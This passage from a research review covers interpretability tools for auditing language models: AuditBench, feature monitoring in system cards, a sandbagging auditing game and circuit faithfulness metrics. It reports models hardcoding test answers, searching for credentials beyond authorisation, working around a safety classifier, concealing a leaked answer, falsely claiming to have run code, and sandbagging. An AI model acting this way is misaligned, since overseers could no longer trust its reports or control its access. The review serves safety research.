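However, other tools did considerably better on the same model, with 14 successful runs for activation oracles and 15 for each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of 12 on which they had adjusted the tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees. The increase from 1 to 8 successful runs is probably too large to be chance alone, but features will usually help less than this.

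Another model hardcodes test cases. When it can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers for the known tests and presents this as a complete solution. Here too the sparse autoencoder revealed relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents missed the behaviour because they asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model an impossible problem and checking its code.

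The difference may be due to how close each clue was to the answer. An auditor who knows that the topic is AI regulation only has to ask for the model's opinion, while one who knows that the topic is programming has to consider thousands of possible faults and think of one that appears only when a problem has no honest solution.

Feature tools can also miss a topic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent identify the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. The feature tool reads activations on 50 generic prompts, which are unlikely to activate anything specific to Anthropic staff. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 on the version trained on conversations, both with supervised fine-tuning against confession. When the model had to write the user's part, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed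 to work at various AI companies and saw that the model's responses differed.

### Why good evidence goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced good evidence when tested without an agent, but didn't make the agent more successful. They give three reasons for the gap.

The agent never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Among models trained on documents, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, although both versions have the same access to the model.

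A tool can also distract the agent. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. As a result, agents with summaries identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty also hurt the agents' results, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

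Finally, agents struggle to turn evidence into the right hypothesis, whether or not the evidence is internal. For example, one planted behaviour makes a model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Some of the gap may come from that separate test, because its judge was given the hidden behaviour in advance. An auditor who didn't know about the hardcoded tests would see a feature for programming formats as one of hundreds of ordinary features rather than as strong evidence. The test was also simpler than a real investigation. For sparse autoencoders, it used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received features from 50 prompts and had to find the relevant ones itself.

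### The same habit can be easy or hard to find

All these results come from models with planted behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters, using 61 small models. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models in a family showed it about equally often. AuditBench has no such control, so some of its models may be easier to audit simply because they show their planted behaviour more often.

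Even with this control, the success of activation oracles, steering and two other tools varied widely between training methods. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the ordinary data of a late training stage, usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it were also hard to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

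Mixing unrelated text into the training data does not reliably make a test harder, despite the earlier evidence that it hides the traces of fine-tuning. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, the accuracy of activation oracles fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in the other four.

These models have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are much simpler than a hidden objective. Still, the results suggest that AuditBench's easiest group, the only one in which white-box tools clearly helped, is a poor guide to real audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easy it is to audit, though it doesn't establish causation.

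### A fuller circuit or a better investigator?

A tool helps an auditor only if it produces relevant evidence, the auditor notices that evidence, and the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 50%, each given that the previous one succeeded. The auditor then succeeds 28% of the time. A tool that always produced relevant evidence would raise this to only 35%. With the original tool, an auditor who drew the right conclusion from 90% of the evidence they noticed would succeed about 50% of the time.

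Whether a fuller circuit would help with the last step depends on why auditors draw the wrong conclusion. It could still help if they fail because they can see features but not how the features are connected.

The AuditBench results suggest that the gap comes mostly from the investigator agent. Scaffolding raised the success rate of text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving the agent any new kind of access to the model. The agent was also a fairly weak model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

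Investigators can also train the model to describe its own behaviour, which leaves them less to interpret. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with small sets of extra weights trained on other models with known behaviours. The adapters identified 59% of AuditBench's behaviours, compared with 44% for the best white-box method in that comparison. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapters' success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it.

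The best evidence that something is missing from the tools comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program that calls a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in 1 of 30.

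LLM agents were given many such cases and asked to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, and switching to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

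The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agents therefore had the equivalent of a circuit's nodes without the edge between them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case auditors would need access to the weights or the circuit. They also say the information may be there and that better tools could extract it.

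The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because it included no circuit-based tool. Agents could only read activations, since steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The behaviours also had causes visible in the prompt, so the tools had less to add than they might have if the motive had been hidden.

When narrow fine-tuning plants a secret word or topic, tools often reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. AI regulation was one such clue. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may not leave such an obvious clue. The tools would then show only concepts that are normal for the prompt, and only the connections between them would be unusual.

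A fuller circuit wouldn't have been enough for the audit of the model that hardcodes test cases to succeed. An edge between features for "impossible problem" and "copy the expected output" would nearly describe the behaviour. But each graph that researchers traced for the reward-model objective explains only one answer to one prompt, so an auditor would first need a prompt that made the model hardcode its answers, and by then could see the fault in the code.

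A circuit is more useful when auditors can already see the behaviour but not the objective behind it. Anyone who asked the model for a recipe could see that it added chocolate, but the recipe could not reveal that the model's objective was to score well with a reward model. In that audit, only the training documents, a few lucky descriptions of activations and the traced circuit connected the habit to the objective.

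## Can internal signals flag deception when their role is misunderstood?

An internal signal can point to misconduct even when investigators are wrong about what it does in the model. For example, when Anthropic monitored its own frontier models, one feature accompanied a reckless search for login credentials but did not simply cause it. A mistake about a signal's role does more damage when developers use the signal to repair the model or judge its intent. Such a mistake can also lead investigators to ignore a correct signal, as they did in a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute.

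### Monitoring a model during training

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes how the company monitored sparse-autoencoder features during the later stages of training:

1. Start with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended). Generate pairs of texts that contrast on each concept, and use them to pick out the features that represent it.
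2. Sample transcripts from training, and record each feature's highest activity anywhere in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that peak is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups. Discard the groups in which the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it.
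5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and have people read the worst ones.

Anthropic also added some features that had stood out when its researchers studied individual transcripts. These steps only require a feature to be unusually active when a transcript contains something worth reading, even if no one can explain what the feature does in the model.

This kind of threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, however well the model behaves, and every extra feature adds more false alarms. Most of the work is therefore the sorting in step 4. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it monitored or how many flags turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can estimate the false positive rate. The sensitivity is also unknown, because people read only the transcripts that the features had flagged.

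The flagged episodes are still informative. In one, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training scenario had left it without a tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, and someone skimming the transcript might well have overlooked it. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral, and that this habit could spread to other tasks. The flag led to a faulty training scenario, which was worth finding whether or not anything in the model resembled guilt.

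### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic's researchers could also test what a feature does in an episode from a coding session. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the files for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and was most active when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

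Using the same transcript, Anthropic found that the model searched less for credentials both when steered away from the feature and when steered strongly towards it. If the feature drove the searching, as one would first assume, steering towards it should have produced more. When steered away from the feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the program's memory at all. When steered strongly towards it, the model in many runs stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on.

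Investigators who had only weakened the feature would have confirmed the wrong account of it. Similarly, anyone who had tested one of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoor features in only one direction would have misjudged it.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. Activating the feature weakly makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it, but activating it strongly triggers what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which overrides the action. In a simplified version of this account, the chance of misconduct is the chance that the idea comes up multiplied by the chance that the model doesn't refuse it.

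| Activity of the feature | Idea comes up | Model refuses the idea | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 9% |

If the feature is normally at the medium level, raising or lowering it reduces misconduct, as in the credential search. If it is normally low, raising it increases misconduct at first and then reduces it. Anthropic saw that pattern in some other settings, although it published the full curve only for the credential search.

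The explanation is plausible but not well established. To support it, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the cosine similarity for those three was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The steering was also artificial, because the researchers added the feature at every token, whereas in the original session it came and went. The feature could have a different effect at its natural strength, on the few tokens where it normally appears.

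### Consequences for monitoring

The monitor relies on correlation, so it did not require a correct account of the feature's role. The feature was active while the model dealt with risky code, which was enough to draw someone's attention to the transcript, whether the feature was promoting the search or suppressing it.

The dual role changes how people should read the scores. If very high activity tends to set off a refusal, some of the highest-scoring transcripts will be ones in which the model considered something dangerous and declined. Ranking transcripts by score would then put these refusals above cases of moderate activity in which the model went ahead. A trend over time would also be ambiguous. If the feature became less active from one version to the next, the model might be misbehaving less, or it might be losing a source of restraint.

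The worst case for such a monitor is a model that does something harmful without representing it as risky. The feature would not activate, and any restraint it provides would also be absent.

Choosing signals by their names can also mislead auditors, for example if they assume that anger or fear will precede harmful behaviour. When Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked to delete, its researchers cut transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even without steering, signals for positive emotions were on average more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think.

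Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think. A monitor could use the finding without that explanation, but only because someone had measured the direction of the relationship.

### Steering as a repair

A developer who thought the "unsafe and risky code" feature drove misconduct might suppress it to fix the model. This would have worked in the credential search. But when the feature is normally high and the model refuses, suppressing it could increase misconduct. With the invented numbers above, lowering the feature from high to medium would raise misconduct from 9% to 48%.

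Amplifying the feature is not an obvious fix either. It would presumably make the model refuse legitimate security work, and where moderate amplification increased misconduct, the developer would have to be sure of amplifying the feature strongly enough. Steering can also distort a model in other ways. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have.

Training against the monitor's signal would be even riskier, since a model could learn to suppress the feature without changing its behavior. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the monitor had revealed, but says it never used the features' activity as a direct training signal.

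The most natural way to use features in a repair would be to find out what training changed. Anthropic tried this and largely failed. Its researchers collected transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had both the trained model and its pretrained predecessor continue them. Training had increased cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's authorisation the most. It had made concealment and destructive actions slightly less common.

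The researchers then tried to trace these shifts to changes in particular representations, but had difficulty doing so. The features that steering had shown to matter were not clearly the ones whose activity had changed during training. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a feature that encouraged an action in an early version of the model might not do so in a later one. A correctly identified role can therefore become outdated as training continues.

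In some cases a much cruder method worked. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct, and found examples that had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. Such examples give a developer something to fix, and finding them requires no knowledge of features. It does require access to the training data, which outside auditors rarely have.

### Evidence of intent

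Deception implies that the model knows one thing and conveys another, so a feature with a suspicious name is not enough to show it. In the credential search, Anthropic concluded that the features suggested the model was aware that its actions were unsafe or crossed a boundary, but were not clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

In a second coding session, a safety classifier (a separate program that screens the model's actions) stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the script. While it wrote the comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of them.

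Another model's descriptions of the model's activations presented the workaround as legitimate and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. When the classifier blocked the workaround too, the model gave up and wrote a clean script. The same features would fit either a dishonest model or one that had misjudged what it was allowed to do.

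Anthropic had stronger evidence from an episode involving an early version of the model. The model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests this was an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight".

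The timing of the features helps separate the accident from the cover-up, which the final answer alone could not have done. But the best evidence of intent is the phrase about looking implausible, which the model wrote in its visible reasoning, so a reader could have caught it without looking at any activations. The features would matter much more for a model that concealed its answer and wrote nothing about doing so.

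By June 2026, Anthropic was making a firmer claim. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware the actions are transgressive. This awareness may mean only that the model represents the actions as rule-breaking. That wouldn't show that the model chose to do wrong, just as a driver's knowledge of the speed limit doesn't show why they exceeded it.

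### Descriptions that may be invented

The descriptions in these episodes came from an activation verbaliser, the part of a natural language autoencoder that turns an activation into words. They are much easier to read than a list of features and can supply information that a single feature lacks, such as whether the model regards a workaround as legitimate. They are also more convincing than they should be, because training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

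Anthropic warns that the verbaliser may confabulate details, so the company relies on concepts that recur, especially across several tokens. This protects against random errors, which are unlikely to repeat, but not against systematic ones. For example, a verbaliser that tended to describe any tense conversation as a test would do so at every token.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, included a partial check on this. Such awareness undermines an audit because a model might behave well only because it believes it is being watched. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of awareness, which the model usually didn't mention, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested awareness in only seven (roughly 0.3%).

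So the verbaliser doesn't report tests everywhere. But the real sessions were mostly mundane, while the audits involved threats of shutdown, dangerous discoveries and other dramatic situations. Anthropic concedes that false readings could be more common in higher-stakes real conversations, the ones an auditor would most want to compare with the audits.

The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, using prompts that described the situation as a test and prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions, so at least one of the two methods must often be measuring something else. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, which is reasonable as long as the methods don't make the same errors.

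### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes using internal signals at a later stage than with Mythos Preview, for which features selected the transcripts that people then read. With Mythos 5.1, behavioural monitoring selected the transcripts, and a Claude investigator then used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

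In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It could not run code in that session. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words indicated that the model "never actually ran it" and was inventing the experiment.

A reader could have established from the transcript alone that the claim was false. The descriptions also suggest that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. Nobody can check that suggestion against the text, and it depends on a tool whose output is sometimes made up. The investigator also had reason to expect misconduct, because another monitor had already flagged the transcripts as concerning.

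In other cases, the model seemed to believe its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, or seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic did not regard any of the findings as a sign of significant misalignment. This use of internal signals may explain misconduct better than the earlier use, but it can't reveal misconduct that the behavioural monitoring has missed.

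For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic turned such readings into scores. A judge model rates each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

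The model's belief that it was being tested appears to have influenced its behaviour in more than two-fifths of its audits. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is.

The score also relies heavily on the readings, although Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions hardly ever state what caused a behaviour. Their experiments used other behaviours, so the result may not carry over, but the judge could be inferring much of the connection between the readings and the behaviour. Showing that the representation affects the choice would require changing the representation and checking whether the choice changes too. The credential search shows why this effect can't be assumed.

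### The sandbagging game

Anthropic's researchers knew their models well and could take their time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what investigators could do without those advantages. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how any of them had been trained.

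The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase they had another 80 and could also train the models. They gave each model a probability of sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
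| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, both worse than the expected result of tossing a coin. After phase one, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Broadly, the sandbagging models made mistakes that looked like real weakness, and some of the sound ones had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. Yew had no quirks. It was a copy of a small model that the investigators already trusted, padded to look larger, and they became suspicious when it performed like a small model.

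The investigators probably exaggerated their estimates somewhat, because they could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every sound model at most 50%. With one team of investigators and so few models, the game also can't provide a reliable error rate for any method.

The deception probes did better than the investigators' verdicts. To build them, the team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting activations. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, at both a middle layer and the final one, and were more consistently high than any other model's. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when they had unlocked its full ability. The difference remained after they accounted for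 whether Cedar had answered correctly.

Although the probe picked out the right model, it may not have been detecting deception in the ordinary sense. In noughts and crosses, it tended to give higher scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. A signal for deliberate mistakes should do the reverse. Taylor and colleagues also note that their models may have no clear concept of themselves as sandbagging, because the other team had directly trained them to underperform and they were not following a plan to do so.

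The probes also raised false alarms. Harmless verbal habits set them off in Baobab and Oak. The investigators could see this happening but had no clean way to subtract the effect. Maple's scores, by contrast, looked high because the investigators had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

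The probe didn't work at all on Oak, the second sandbagger. A good test kept the investigators from being misled. They told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as the model's results got worse. On Oak the score didn't rise, so they disregarded the probe's readings for that model.

The investigators could use that test to identify a failed probe, but not to gain enough confidence in one that had worked. They were unsure what the probes had learned to detect, so they gave Cedar's scores little weight and relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. Taylor and colleagues think that examining which words triggered the probes more closely could have justified somewhat more trust, though not a confident verdict. The investigators could use the probe without a full circuit, but they needed to know enough about it to distinguish a real signal from a verbal habit.

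The same problem is easier to deal with in Anthropic's monitor. When a feature flags a transcript, a reader can usually tell whether the model was hunting for credentials or writing a story about a thief. Reading is a much weaker check on sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like a real one. A misunderstood signal is therefore most useful for misconduct that people can recognise once it is flagged.

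For sandbagging, the most effective follow-up was to train the model on a single correct answer from the test. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the investigators reversed their verdict. They ran out of time to try this on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged. The training sometimes also helped models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the investigators remained suspicious of it.

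Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not they have detected any. The training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and a developer who only wants an accurate measurement doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging. The researchers caution that the training may work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

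## Can an auditor tell how incomplete or mistaken a circuit is?

Auditors can find many faults in a recovered circuit, but they can't show that it is complete or that its labels are right. A deployed model has no known correct circuit to compare against, so they have to judge a recovered circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit can reproduce that behaviour well and still lack important parts.

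### What faithfulness measures

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, auditors replace everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour is left. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual formula for tasks with a right and a wrong answer:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit gap in the circuit) / (logit gap in the full model)

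The logit gap is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The hand-made IOI circuit's 87% score is based on this gap. Other researchers use the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, where lower is better.

A high score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that it includes everything that contributes. If the toy "cobalt" backdoor had a second detector for the word "indigo", a circuit traced on prompts containing "cobalt" could score 100% without that detector. A low score suggests that something is missing but doesn't identify it. A score well above 100% probably means that the circuit lacks something that restrains the behaviour in the full model.

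The score also depends on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and each had used a different procedure. On the IOI circuit, replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score. In the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. The score fell when the replacement values came from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts.

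Even the order of averaging changes the result. Suppose the model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

Whether an edge belongs in the circuit can depend on the values used to replace its activity. For example, one tiny compiled transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's activity with its activity on another prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks useless. But replacing it with zeros erases the positions, which makes the edge look essential. Auditors therefore have to decide what the circuit should explain before they can ask whether it is complete.

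### Selected components or selected edges

A recovered circuit is a set of edges. Many researchers test it by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, researchers keep only the edges that the method selected.

Suppose a circuit for the toy backdoor includes the gate's edge to the suppressor but omits its edge to the payload writer. Source-level evaluation keeps both edges, so the circuit performs as it would if it included both.

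Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for a simple copying skill in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture weighted by frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and word source, on fresh sequences, which gave 75 circuits.

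They then tested the core of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core gave the right answer about 12% of the time at the edge level, but 85 percentage points more often at the source level. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The complete circuits did much better than the core at the edge level, recovering at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

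Miller and colleagues got a higher score for the IOI circuit at the edge level, so source-level evaluation doesn't always make a circuit look better. The two studies used different metrics, and extra edges may also carry signals that work against the right answer. Either way, auditors who make claims about edges should test those edges.

### Different circuits for the same job

The 75 circuits differed considerably, even when ACDC ran repeatedly on the same kind of words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run had 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another run's test sequences.

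The circuits for rare and common words differed too, but this may not mean that the models copy them by different mechanisms. When Makou and colleagues added the edges found for only one condition to the shared core, accuracy in the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did in that condition. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorised table under another. In six of these models, separate groups of components handled the two jobs, and edges specific to one job gave no benefit on the other.

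ACDC keeps some interchangeable edges and removes others, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. An auditor who runs it once therefore can't claim to have found the only mechanism. Repeating the search might change a detailed account of how a backdoor's signal travels from one head to the next.

Coarser claims about these circuits are safer. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. Heads already known for copying were also concentrated in the core, which included every induction head in the one-billion-parameter model. Despite the disagreement about edges, an auditor could have learned a good deal from these circuits about which heads to monitor.

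The same may apply to removal. Disabling any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to less than half a percent, so removing any of them would have been enough to stop the behaviour. But that test doesn't measure what else the removal would damage.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Auditors with several candidate circuits might choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this choice is wrong. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size that the same discovery method produced for the same task. They used KL divergence to score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, and measured on 100 other prompts how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the Greater-Than task, a valid one. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave such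 answers less often.

The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effects of edges, while Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The losses are averages over the misranked pairs.

| Discovery method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Loss in points | Misranked, zeros | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
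| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |

Under the ordinary procedure, which takes replacement values from other prompts, choosing by score usually gives the better circuit, and the loss from a wrong choice is only a point or two. When the replacement values are zeros, choosing by score is little better than chance. Other versions of faithfulness didn't solve the problem. Across the four methods, under the ordinary procedure, scores based on the logit gap misranked 16.4% of pairs and scores based on the probability gap misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

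Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit take input from components outside it, so replacing those inputs also changes how the circuit's own components behave.

Suppose the gate in the toy backdoor opens when its total input reaches 5. On a triggered prompt, the carrier supplies 4, and an ordinary component that recognises programming questions supplies 2. The recovered circuit omits the second component, so the test replaces that component's output with its output on another prompt, which might be 0. The gate then receives only 4 and stays shut. As a result, a circuit with the correct gate fails the test, while a circuit with a less selective head in the gate's place might pass.

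To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their original values, without changing either circuit. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then got the better score, and the reversal also held on new prompts. In 60 of the pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so chance may explain some of the reversals where the two scores were close.

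The misranking rates don't measure how often faithfulness favours the wrong mechanism. The researchers' measure of behaviour also replaces signals from outside the circuit, so it would penalise the toy circuit with the correct gate too. Some disagreement between faithfulness and this measure is natural, because two circuits can give the same answers with quite different probabilities.

Comparing a candidate with a published circuit isn't necessarily safer. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, the published circuit gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time, and three of the four discovery methods did slightly better on average.

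### Backups and components that oppose the answer

Repeating a search can't reveal components that the method misses every time. These can include backups, such as the heads that take over the copying when the IOI circuit loses its name mover heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed eight of these backups along with the three main name movers, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

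Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main components are working. They therefore measure each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

If removing a head has no effect while the main components are in place but a large effect once they are removed, the head is probably a backup. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to the circuit cut one measure of the circuit's incompleteness by only about half, from 0.47 to 0.24. Auditors can use the method only after finding the main components.

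In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that such components are dormant. They argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all along. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks as if they had switched on. For small and moderate changes, they describe a component's contribution E as a straight line:

E = own + γλ

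A component's contribution is own + γλ, where own is its contribution without the main signal, γ is its response to the signal, and λ is the signal's strength. λ is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. An invented counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 therefore contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The change from negative to positive can look like a change of role, but γ is −3 in all three cases.

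Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 components and directions that the main signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted to their contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at other strengths fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of ten heads fitted the pattern, all as counterweights, so other kinds of backup remain possible.

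The dispute affects where auditors should look. They can detect a counterweight in the intact model by searching for components that lower the score of the right answer, but they can find a truly dormant backup only after disabling something else.

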